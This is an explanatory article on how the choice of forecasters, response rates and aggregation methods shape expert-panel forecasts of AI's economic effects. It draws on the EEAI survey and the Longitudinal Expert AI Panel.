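# How the choice of forecasters changes aggregate forecasts of AI's effects

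## What a forecasting panel is and how its membership moves the result

A forecasting panel is a set of people whose forecasts an organiser collects and combines. The combined figure or distribution is called the aggregate, and is usually a median or a mean. Central banks have long surveyed panels of economists about inflation and growth, and since the early 2010s researchers have put similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI) to computer scientists, economists, company staff and practised forecasters. The public usually hears the results as what "the median expert expects". That number depends on who sat on the panel as well as on the evidence about AI.

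Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (EEAI), surveyed economists, AI experts (staff of AI companies and AI policy researchers), the general public and superforecasters (people selected for very high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The EEAI survey included forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Assuming that scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of 3.5% for 2045–2049, while the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. The median for the 64 economists and 47 AI experts who answered, taken together, was 4.0%. A different ratio of economists to AI experts could have changed that combined median even if every individual forecast had stayed the same.

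### From target population to aggregate

Survey statisticians use the term "total survey error" for all the errors that can separate a published estimate from the true value in a population. Groves and Lyberg, in *Total survey error*, trace the idea to the gap between ideal random samples, which give unbiased estimates, and surveys in practice. They add that measuring each error requires burdensome designs, which most surveys skip. *Chinks in the armor*, a Statistics Canada article, separates sampling error, which comes from chance in who is selected, from seven kinds of non-sampling error, including faults in the list of people to sample from, non-response, mismeasurement and data processing errors. Expert panels on AI face all of these errors, and Karger and colleagues documented their recruitment in enough detail for a reader to follow it from start to finish.

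The target population is everyone whose views the panel should represent. One group in the EEAI survey was economists working on AI. To qualify, a person needed a PhD in economics or a related field, a job as an economist at an organisation in an OECD country, at least one publication on the economics of AI, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. Each condition affects the result by excluding some people. An economist who advises a bank on automation and never publishes is excluded, for example, and may well expect a different pace of adoption than a professor would.

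No register of such people exists, so the researchers had to build a sampling frame, the list of people to invite. They drew on people who had written papers about technological change that mention AI, speakers and participants at events about AI and the economy, and staff of the top 100 economics institutions. Any frame leaves some people out, and in this one the events all took place in the United States or online, although the population spans the OECD. For AI companies, the researchers invited 454 people from a list of leading language-model developers and 1,755 from a list of the best-funded private AI companies, before removing duplicates. If the response rate is the same for both lists, the second supplies about four-fifths of the "industry view".

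The researchers also had to choose whom to invite from each pool. They invited authors in descending order of citations, adjusted for the age of the paper, and sampled at random from most of the other pools. They set a quota for each leading model developer but exceeded some of the quotas because of clerical errors, in the worst case with 65 people against a quota of 50.

A panel's membership also depends on who replies. Of the 4,866 experts whom the researchers contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, at $100 an hour. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who reply would forecast differently from those who do not. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes a conference keynote speaker who refused the questionnaire as "biased" and complained that it showed no understanding of AI's failures. The speaker's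 scepticism thus kept a sceptical forecast out of the results. Some respondents also expect participation to be skewed. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have subjective experience, one participant expected specialists in the subject to give higher estimates because of self-selection. Another expected the social scientists who took part to be the less sceptical ones.

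Researchers can remove forecasters from a panel after they have replied. Once data collection had ended, Karger and colleagues checked respondents against the population criteria again, using an improved AI-based search and information gathered by human assistants. This reduced the number of economists from 90 to 69 and the whole expert sample from 147 to 121. Some analyses exclude more people. For one breakdown of the 2050 growth forecasts, the researchers dropped 15.6% of the economists' distributions and 40.5% of the public's, because those answers implied a negative variance for growth outside the rapid scenario. That breakdown therefore describes only the people who answered coherently.

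The last step is to combine the forecasts. In their main results, the researchers take the median of everyone's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts separately. For economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, this gives a range from 1.2% to 5.5%. When the researchers instead fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and averaged the curves, the range was 1.2% to 6.4%. Forecasts can also be weighted at this step, either by past accuracy or by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights in turn until the weighted sample matches known totals on several characteristics. A repeated survey goes through every step again each round. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes how forecasters who enter, skip and return can move the combined inflation forecast of a European Central Bank survey without any new information.

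### Mean and median

Suppose a panel consists of economists, who all forecast 2.5% growth, and technologists, who all forecast 10%. If technologists make up a share s of the panel, the mean forecast is 2.5 + 7.5s percent, so raising their share by ten percentage points always raises the mean by 0.75 points. The median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, stays at 2.5% while economists are the majority and jumps to 10% when technologists become the majority. In a panel of 51 people with 26 economists, replacing one economist with a technologist raises the median by 7.5 points and the mean by about 0.15.

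Members of real groups disagree with each other, which makes the jump smaller. Suppose the economists' answers are spread evenly from 1.5% to 3.5% and the technologists' from 6% to 14%. The mean and median are still 2.5% for the economists and 10% for the technologists.

| Technologists' share | Mean | Median, no spread within groups | Median, with spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
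| 20% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| 40% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.25% | anywhere from 2.5% to 10% | anywhere from 3.5% to 6% |
| 60% | 7.0% | 10% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 8.5% | 10% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When answers vary within each group, the median rises slowly while economists are a clear majority of the panel, then jumps across the gap between 3.5% and 6%, where nobody's answer falls. If the two groups' answers overlapped, there would be no gap and the median would rise gradually.

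The median is usually recommended because a single extreme forecast, such as 400% growth, barely moves it. But when a panel is split almost evenly between two camps, the median is less stable than the mean, and a few more people from one profession accepting the invitation can determine the headline forecast.

### Splitting the gap between two panels

Suppose two panels answer the same question and their means differ. Part of the gap may come from group mix, the share of each profession in each panel. The rest is the recruitment effect, the difference that remains within the same profession. Write w for a group's share of the first panel and m for its mean forecast there, and w′ and m′ for the same quantities in the second panel. The first panel's mean is Σwm and the second's is Σw′m′. Subtract one from the other, add and take away Σw′m, and the gap falls into two sums:

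Σw′m′ − Σwm = Σ(w′ − w)m + Σw′(m′ − m)

The first sum is the group-mix part, which changes the shares and holds each profession's forecast at its first-panel value. The second is the recruitment part, which compares the two panels' forecasts within each profession and weights the differences by the second panel's shares.

For example, suppose the first panel is 80% economists, whose forecasts average 2.5%, and 20% technologists, whose forecasts average 10%. Its mean is 4.0%. The second panel is split evenly, with economists averaging 3% and technologists 12%, so its mean is 7.5%. Of the 3.5-point gap, group mix accounts for (0.5 − 0.8) × 2.5 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 10 = 2.25 points, and recruitment for 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 points.

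Demographers have made this kind of split since 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each subgroup. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, show that her method is a special case of the regression technique economists apply to wage gaps. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, write the two terms just as above, in regression notation, and label them "explained" and "unexplained". Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the analyst needs only the shares and the group figures, so nobody has to release individual answers.

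The size of each part depends on which panel serves as the reference. If the change in shares is valued at the second panel's forecasts instead, group mix accounts for 2.7 points in the example and recruitment for 0.8. Kitagawa's two-part version averages the two panels, which here gives about 2.5 and 1.0. Her three-part version adds a separate interaction term, which is 0.45 points in the example and arises because the second panel has more of the group whose forecast rose most. None of these versions is the correct one, so an analyst who reports a split should say which reference it uses and ideally show that the other gives a similar result.

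"Recruitment" is also too narrow a name for the second part, which includes every difference between two groups with the same label, such as the month of the survey, the wording of the question and the fee. Its size depends on how finely the analyst divides the groups. The EEAI survey's 69 economists consist of 24 who work on AI, 43 who work on growth and technology, and 2 from a list of well-known economists. If they were compared with a panel with many Nobel laureates, a split by profession would attribute any difference to recruitment, while a split by type of economist would attribute some of it to group mix.

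### A weaker rule for medians

The formula applies to means, but most AI surveys publish medians, and a pooled median is not a weighted sum of group medians. In the EEAI survey, the median probability of the "slow" AI scenario was 39.9% among 69 economists and 30.0% among 52 AI experts. For all 121 together it was 30.0%, even though the economists were the majority. This can happen when many answers bunch at one round number. *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* (Jann, 2024) describes a variant for statistics other than the mean. It requires individual answers, because it replaces each one with its recentred influence function, which is roughly the pull of that answer on the statistic. For a median, the pull depends on how densely answers cluster around it, so the variant's approximation is worst when the middle is empty, as in the toy panel.

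A weaker rule holds for medians: the median of a pooled panel lies between the lowest and highest of its groups' medians. If H is the highest group median, at least half of the members of every group answer at or below H, because their own group's median is no higher than H. At least half of the whole panel therefore answers at or below H, so the pooled median cannot exceed it. The same reasoning in reverse shows that the pooled median cannot fall below the lowest group median. The rule also holds for weighted medians, provided the group medians and the pooled median use the same weights.

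A panel with an even number of members needs a separate check, because its median is by convention the midpoint of the two middle answers. The pooled median could exceed H only if exactly half of the panel answered at or below H, and then every group must also split exactly in half there. In that case, the pooled panel's lower middle answer is the highest of the groups' lower middle answers. The group it comes from has an upper middle answer at least as high as the pooled panel's. The pooled median is therefore no higher than that group's median, which is at most H.

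The rule gives a quick bound on how much the mix of groups can matter. Karger and colleagues report unconditional forecasts of growth up to 2030 (ones that assume no particular scenario), with medians from 2.4% to 2.5% across economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Changing the mix of those four groups could not move the pooled median outside that range. For the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, the four medians run from 3.5% to 5.3%, so the mix can move the pooled median more.

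The range can also show that group mix alone does not explain a difference between two panels. If a second panel of the same professions has a pooled median outside the first panel's range, at least one profession's median must have moved. A pooled median inside the range does not show whether any did. This comparison works only if the analyst first removes any profession that appears in only one of the panels.

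### Uncertainty within forecasters, disagreement between them

A panel's forecasts can be widely spread because each person is unsure, or because sure people disagree. The difference matters here, since exchanging one forecaster for another shifts the centre of a panel only so far as the two disagree. To separate the two sources, imagine picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome Y from that person's probability distribution. With I for the forecaster, the variance of the outcome splits exactly:

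Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I])

The first term, the within-forecaster variance, is the average of each forecaster's uncertainty. The second, the between-forecaster variance, is the variance of their mean forecasts.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters of 2030 growth. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Both attach a standard deviation of 0.9 points to the rapid forecast and 0.6 to the other. These figures give A an overall mean of 4.4% and a variance of 9.18, and B a mean of 2.76% and a variance of 1.57. The within-forecaster variance is the average of the two variances, 5.38. Each mean is 0.82 points from their midpoint, so the between-forecaster variance is 0.67. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for about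 11% of the total variance, although A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does. Most of the total comes from A's uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

The researchers then split each part by scenario. This method also counts disagreements within a scenario that cancel out in a forecaster's overall mean, and it puts the share of disagreement in the same example at about 14%. In the real forecasts, by this method, disagreement accounts for about 16% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. For labour force participation in 2050, the share is about 40% among economists and about 62% among AI experts. Panel membership therefore matters much more for the long-range labour question than for near-term growth. The total spread in the growth forecasts is wide, though, so even the 16% share corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 percentage points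 across economists' mean forecasts.

### What resampling the respondents can measure

Two standard checks measure how much an aggregate depends on particular respondents. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws a panel of the same size at random from the respondents, allowing repeats, recomputes the aggregate, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much the aggregate would vary with another draw of similar people. In a leave-one-out test, the analyst removes one person, or one whole group, and records how much the aggregate changes.

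Both catch real weaknesses. In the toy panel with 26 technologists and 25 economists, removing one technologist takes the median from 10% to 6.25%, the midpoint of an even split. A bootstrap of the same panel lands on 10% a little over half of the time and on 2.5% otherwise, which is a clear enough warning. (A bootstrap that redraws within each profession keeps the mix fixed and would miss the problem entirely.)

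Neither check can reach people who never replied, because every redrawn panel consists of people who did. *Total Survey Error framework*, a set of course notes, gives the usual definition of non-response bias for a mean: the mean among respondents minus the mean for the whole sample. If a fraction r of the sample replies, the same quantity equals

(1 − r) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

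Suppose 1,000 economists are invited to forecast and 50 accept, with an average forecast of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 2.6%, and removing any one of the 50 barely changes the average. If the other 950 would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited is about 4.9%, so the panel's average is 2.4 points too low. More replies from similar economists would narrow the interval without correcting this error. When 3% of the people invited take part, as in the EEAI survey's expert groups, the bias is 97% of any difference between the average forecasts of those who took part and those who did not.

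Analysts need information beyond the replies to judge how non-respondents would have answered. They can compare respondents with the sampling frame on known traits such as age or country, which helps only if those traits are correlated with the forecast. They can also follow up with a small random sample of non-respondents. Müller and Bostrom tried this with 28 people from two of their groups, sending personal emails that explained the purpose. Three answered. Two of them expected human-level machine intelligence earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected it later, but said they had too few answers to judge confidently. The three who replied may also differ from the 25 who did not.

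### Describing a profession and predicting the future

How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. A panel meant to describe what a profession believes needs a clearly defined population, a sampling frame that covers it, random selection and a high response rate. In such a panel, an economist with an unusual forecast counts as much as any other. A panel meant to predict what will happen needs accurate forecasters whose errors differ, and it need not resemble any population. For example, Karger and colleagues recruited superforecasters through existing contacts, which is a reasonable way to find good forecasters but a poor way to sample a profession.

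Many surveys serve both aims at once. In the EEAI survey, the researchers weight economists so that the sample resembles the people they invited, which is a step towards description. They left the other groups unweighted, and caution that those results characterise the recruited samples only. They prefer the median of each percentile because they expect it to be the more accurate estimate, a reason that belongs to prediction. Their averaged curves are for description again. The curves are there to show the full range of expert views, and the researchers cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. (A calibrated forecaster is one whose 70% events happen 70% of the time.)

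In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that surveys can show the distribution of opinion within a field. But they add that no expert has a track record on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, so knowing a field well is weak evidence of being right about it. They also say that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will change the economy. A computer scientist who expects such systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, and the average of their dates would not be a forecast of either event.

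The aims still conflict when there is a single well-defined question. Describing the toy panel accurately takes two numbers, 2.5% for economists and 10% for technologists. With one technologist for every four economists, the mean is 4%, which nobody on the panel believes. That mean might still be a more accurate prediction than either group's number if each group knows something the other doesn't. But the four-to-one ratio would then have to be justified on grounds of accuracy, and the number of people from each profession who happened to accept an invitation doesn't justify it.

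## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: comparing professions within one panel

The ratio of economists to technologists on a panel matters only if the two groups forecast differently. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute since June 2025, allows a direct check because computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers all answer the same five or six questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three monthly surveys, or waves. Of the experts invited, 339 completed at least one wave, and the researchers found few differences between the professions. The strength of this evidence depends on who the 339 were and how large a difference the researchers could have detected.

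### Who LEAP invited and who took part

The researchers wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. Among computer scientists, they invited the 200 most cited authors in AI and 100 highly cited people who had started publishing within the past 12 years, because total citations favour older researchers. They also invited lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two large machine learning conferences. The economists came from lists of the most cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and from the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from all fields. From industry, they invited named contributors to leading language models and randomly selected technical staff at private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, they picked five research staff at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

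These lists produced too few respondents, so the researchers invited more staff from each company, people who had attended events on the economics of AI, and up to 20 more people from each think tank where at most 10% had replied. The participation rates below are calculated from the resulting counts, which Murphy and colleagues report. The groups here are based on how the researchers found each person, which may not match the person's current job.

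| Group | Initial list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Industry staff were the least willing to take part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, which probably attracts engineers at leading AI companies less than it attracts think-tank researchers.

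The table includes 280 of the 339 participants, and referrals probably account for many of the other 59. The researchers let respondents suggest other experts, which added 172 invitations. Panels built by referral tend to consist of like-minded acquaintances, so they asked each person for two names they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This helps, but the opponents people can name usually belong to their own circles. Referred people had to meet the criteria of another pool or have 1,000 citations (300 for students and postgraduate researchers), and this rule removed only seven of those who enrolled.

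After sorting everyone by current job, the researchers had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Many of the other 56 had joined the panel through the computer science lists or by referral.

Two further groups answered the same questions. The researchers invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them, and 60 took part. The other group is a public sample of about 1,400 people, most of whom had already worked through long studies for the Institute on an online platform. The researchers later added people over 50 who identify as Republicans and people without a college degree, then weighted the sample to match the US population. Even with these adjustments, the sample differs from the general public, because few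 people have completed several weeks of forecasting exercises.

The experts who replied also differed from those on the initial lists. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the initial lists. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the initial lists but 8% of respondents. The researchers reweighted the responses by raking to correct for both differences, as well as for age, experience, gender, education and continent, and gave each profession a quarter of the total weight. The weights left the typical median forecast unchanged and moved the most affected median by 0.38 standard deviations of the individual forecasts. Weighting counts each lab employee who replied about twice, but it adds no information about those who declined.

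### Results from the first three waves

The clearest difference was between experts and the public. The median expert predicted that workers would use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. For driverless vehicles' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, the medians were 20% for experts and 12% for the public. Murphy and colleagues also compared the groups on 14 questions where either a higher or a lower answer clearly means faster AI progress. These questions produced 68 forecasts, counting each date and percentile separately. The public expected significantly less progress than experts in 71% of these forecasts and significantly more in 21%.

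Superforecasters were closer to the experts. The two groups did not differ significantly in 69% of the forecasts, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some of the differences were large. The median superforecaster expected driverless vehicles to make 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, less than half the experts' figure. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered products to earn 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

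The researchers compared all six pairs of the four professions on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 tests. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, which *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's 2025 announcement of the results, describes as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, and if the tests were independent, 32 or more would occur only about one time in a hundred. But the tests overlap heavily. They reuse the same people, and an economist who forecasts few driverless trips for 2027 will usually forecast few for 2030 as well. One unusual group of respondents on one question can therefore produce several significant results.

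### How large a difference the tests could miss

A non-significant difference between two professions can mean that they agree or that the groups were too small to reveal a disagreement. Murphy and colleagues note that their subgroup comparisons have less statistical power than their other comparisons. The group sizes allow a rough estimate of how much less.

The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the forecasts from two groups together and checks whether one group's forecasts tend to rank higher. They measured the size of a difference with Cliff's δ. To calculate it, compare every member of one group with every member of the other, take the share of pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher, and subtract the share in which the second person's is higher. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to be higher, and a δ of 1 means everyone in the first group is above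 everyone in the second. If two groups of n₁ and n₂ people come from the same distribution, and ties are ignored, the standard error of δ is

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (3n₁n₂)]

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. LEAP's second wave had 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists, 97 policy researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (*Wave 2*, 2025).

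| Comparison | Group sizes | δ detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists and industry staff | 60 and 57 | 0.30 |
| Computer scientists and policy researchers | 63 and 97 | 0.26 |
| All experts and superforecasters | 277 and 58 | 0.23 |
| All experts and the public | 277 and 1,022 | 0.11 |

The formula agrees well with the published results. For example, Murphy and colleagues report a δ of −0.093 between experts and the public on one drug-sales forecast, with a p-value of 0.018. The formula gives a p-value of 0.017.

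It is misleading to compare the 91% of forecasts on which the public differed from experts with the 7.8% of tests on which professions differed from each other, because the comparison with the public could detect differences less than half as large as the tests between professions could. On work hours, experts and the public differed by a δ of 0.29. The test between economists and industry staff would have missed a difference of that size about one time in four. The average δ between experts and the public across all 68 forecasts was 0.16, which the same test would have missed about two times in three.

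The 408 tests are more informative together than individually. If every pair of professions had differed by 0.16 on every forecast, about a third of the tests should have been significant. Only 7.8% were, which is the rate a typical difference of about 0.05 would produce. That figure is imprecise because the tests overlap, but it is hard to reconcile with a large and general divide between economists and AI company staff. Large differences on two or three questions remain possible, as do small differences on most.

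The choice of questions may also explain some of the agreement. In the first three waves, the researchers asked for unconditional forecasts of capabilities, adoption and investment. In the EEAI survey, economists and AI experts disagreed mainly about a conditional forecast, growth in the rapid scenario.

### Disagreement within each profession

LEAP's experts disagree with each other a great deal, whatever their profession. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, pooled the curves, and split the variance into the two parts described in the previous section. Averaged over all the questions that allowed it, 51% of the experts' variance lay between forecasters and 49% within them. Among the public, 63% lay between forecasters. Three percentiles give little information about extreme outcomes, so the split depends partly on the shape of curve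 the researchers chose.

Profession can account for only a small part of this variation, even allowing for the weak tests. Suppose two professions have equal numbers of forecasters, and their forecasts follow bell curves of the same width. A δ of 0.30, the difference the smallest comparison would usually detect, puts the two averages a little over half a standard deviation apart. The difference between the professions would account for about 7% of the variance between forecasters, and the rest would come from disagreement within each profession.

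For work hours in 2030, the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Differences between forecasters accounted for 47% of its variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 15 points. A δ of 0.30 would mean a gap of about 8 points between two professions. Raising one profession's share of the panel by ten percentage points would then move the average forecast by 0.8 points, roughly as much as it would change by chance if the researchers drew another 277 similar experts.

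Who accepts the invitation within each profession can matter far more than the mix of professions. A quarter of LEAP's experts forecast 9% or less for work hours, and another quarter forecast 30% or more. If economists' forecasts are similarly spread out, a panel that attracted mostly economists with low forecasts could report less than a third of the figure from a panel that attracted mostly economists with high forecasts, even with the same mix of professions. Comparing professions within LEAP cannot reveal this effect because LEAP recruited every group the same way.

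### People who publish their forecasts

The agreement inside LEAP contrasts with public statements by AI company leaders, some of which Murphy and colleagues collected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and put human-level AI perhaps five to ten years away.

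LEAP's median expert expected slower change. For example, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert forecast that the number of white-collar jobs in the US would grow by 2% by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare such statements directly with LEAP's questions. Amodei's figure describes something that could happen, while a median forecast is the middle of a range.

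Tom Cunningham's 2025 chart, which compares the forecasts of "AI insiders" with those of economists, also relies on people who made their forecasts public. Such a comparison can exaggerate the difference between two professions, because people with moderate views have less reason to publish. To see how large this effect could be using LEAP's numbers, suppose economists and company staff hold the same range of views about work hours, with a median of 18%. If only the quarter of economists with the lowest forecasts and the quarter of company staff with the highest publish, that selection alone will leave readers seeing economists forecast 9% or less and insiders forecast 30% or more.

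It is unclear how much of the public divide arises this way. LEAP's results suggest that ordinary members of the professions are closer together than their best-known voices, which supports the idea that selection plays a substantial part. But LEAP provides little evidence about the insiders. It has only 20 respondents from the five leading companies, so a comparison with 60 economists would need a δ of about 0.42, or a gap of about 12 points on the work-hours question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Staff of top labs were also underrepresented among respondents, and those with the most ambitious expectations may have been too busy to answer, or not allowed to. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information, so the forecasts on those questions leave out some of the best-informed people.

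Company leaders' forecasts may differ from those of their own staff too. Leaders have private knowledge of what is coming and a financial interest in bold predictions, and Murphy and colleagues suggest this interest may distort what they say. A panel of anonymous engineers can reduce the influence of financial interest, but a forecast from an engineer who knows less about the company's plans can't show whether the leader is right.

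### Asking what a future panel will say

The researchers compared the leaders' claims about general capabilities with answers to a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and outcompetes any human software engineer. The moderate scenario lies between them. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

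The researchers had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. A reader raised the problem in comments on the Institute's announcement, and titotal set it out in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. In the commenter's comparison, forecasting that a candidate will receive 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

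To see how far apart the two can be, let p be a forecaster's probability that rapid progress really is the best match in 2030. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in that case, and b the share who would choose it anyway if another scenario fitted better. The forecaster's expected vote for "rapid" is

pa + (1 − p)b

If the panel always judges correctly and unanimously, a is 1, b is 0 and the expected vote equals p. Members of real panels disagree. The table shows four forecasters who would all answer 23%.

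| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Vote for "rapid" if it fits best (a) | Vote for "rapid" if it does not (b) | Expected vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 30% | 72% | 2% | 23% |

The researchers asked only for the expected vote, so nobody can recover the probability from the answers. The question was also long and complicated, and titotal argues that many respondents probably misread it, so some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities and others predicted votes.

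The Institute corrected its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. In a separate exchange, Murphy agreed that the results should also mention that respondents were choosing only the "best matching" of three scenarios, since they could choose "rapid" for a world that falls well short of the description. The LEAP team maintained that the error does not affect the report's main findings. That is reasonable for forecasts such as work hours, which rest on separate questions, but less convincing for the contrast with company leaders on general capabilities, where the 23% was the main evidence.

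The researchers worded the question indirectly because LEAP rewards accurate forecasts, so they need an outcome to score against. No official statistic records whether progress has been "rapid", so they use a vote by the panel. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that can be scored, which would separate people's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

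Mixing forecasts of AI progress with forecasts of the panel's votes can also hide disagreement between professions. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and an industry researcher gives it a 40% chance, but both know the panel well and expect about a quarter of its members to choose "rapid". They will give the same answer. Three of the 14 questions in the comparisons between professions depend on a future panel vote: the scenarios, the cognitive limitations of AI, and the barriers to its adoption. Similar answers on those three are weaker evidence of agreement than similar answers about ride-hailing trips. Answers can also differ because groups have different expectations of the panel. The average member of the public gave 26% for the rapid scenario, slightly above the experts' 23%, although the public expected slower progress on most questions. The public may have expected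 the panel to be more impressed by AI than the experts expected it to be.

The outcome of a vote also depends on who is on the panel at the time. Suppose that in 2030, 50% of industry staff and 10% of economists would choose "rapid". If the panel has equal numbers of each, the result is 30%. If some industry staff have left and the rest make up only a fifth of the panel, the result is 18%. A forecaster who answered 30% in 2025 would be right in the first case and 12 points too high in the second, even though AI is the same in both. Weighting can also change the result. Policy researchers were 35% of LEAP's early respondents but carry 25% of the weight in its results, so weighted and unweighted votes could give different outcomes.

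Here the mix of groups changes both the aggregate and the event that the panel is forecasting, whereas in ordinary forecasts it changes only the aggregate. An organiser can limit the problem by fixing in advance which groups will vote and how much weight each will have, and by publishing each profession's vote separately. Even then, the result will depend on which members of each profession are still answering in 2030.

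## The same questions put to two expert panels

Measuring how much LEAP's results depend on recruitment requires a second panel from the same professions, recruited separately and asked the same questions. In February 2026, the LEAP researchers sent their panel a shortened version of the EEAI survey, and Karger and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance in the EEAI survey and 20% in LEAP.

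The shortened survey kept the three scenarios for AI in 2030 and the questions on GDP growth, labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who work or are looking for work) and the share of national wealth owned by the richest tenth of households. The EEAI survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and LEAP's members answered between 9 February and 2 March 2026. In both surveys, "AI experts" covers company staff and policy researchers. It excludes computer scientists, whom the EEAI researchers did not recruit as a separate group.

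The table gives the median probability of the rapid scenario, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Group | EEAI respondents | EEAI | LEAP respondents | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 121 | 10% (5–20%) | 231 | 20% (10–30%) |
| Economists | 69 | 10% (7–20%) | 54 | 20% (10–30%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 15% (5–20%) | 126 | 23% (12–30%) |
| Computer scientists | none | none | 51 | 15% (10–25%) |
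| Superforecasters | 38 | 10% (5–15%) | 55 | 15% (10–28%) |
| General public | 401 | 19% (5–25%) | 706 | 20% (15–29%) |

The gap between the two sets of economists is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging from the quartiles, Cliff's δ is roughly 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.1 for groups of 69 and 54.

### Whether the mix of professions explains the gap

Economists made up 57% of the EEAI survey's experts and 23% of LEAP's. In both surveys, the median AI expert gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the median economist did, so LEAP's smaller share of economists should raise its overall figure. That effect is limited, because LEAP's economists had a median of 20% and its AI experts 23%, and any combination of the two groups has a median within that range. If LEAP had recruited economists and AI experts in the EEAI survey's proportions, its figure would still have been at least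 twice the EEAI figure of 10%.

The EEAI survey's two groups had medians of 10% and 15%, so no mix of them could reach LEAP's median of 20%. Leaving out LEAP's computer scientists would not lower its overall median, because their median of 15% was the lowest of LEAP's three professions.

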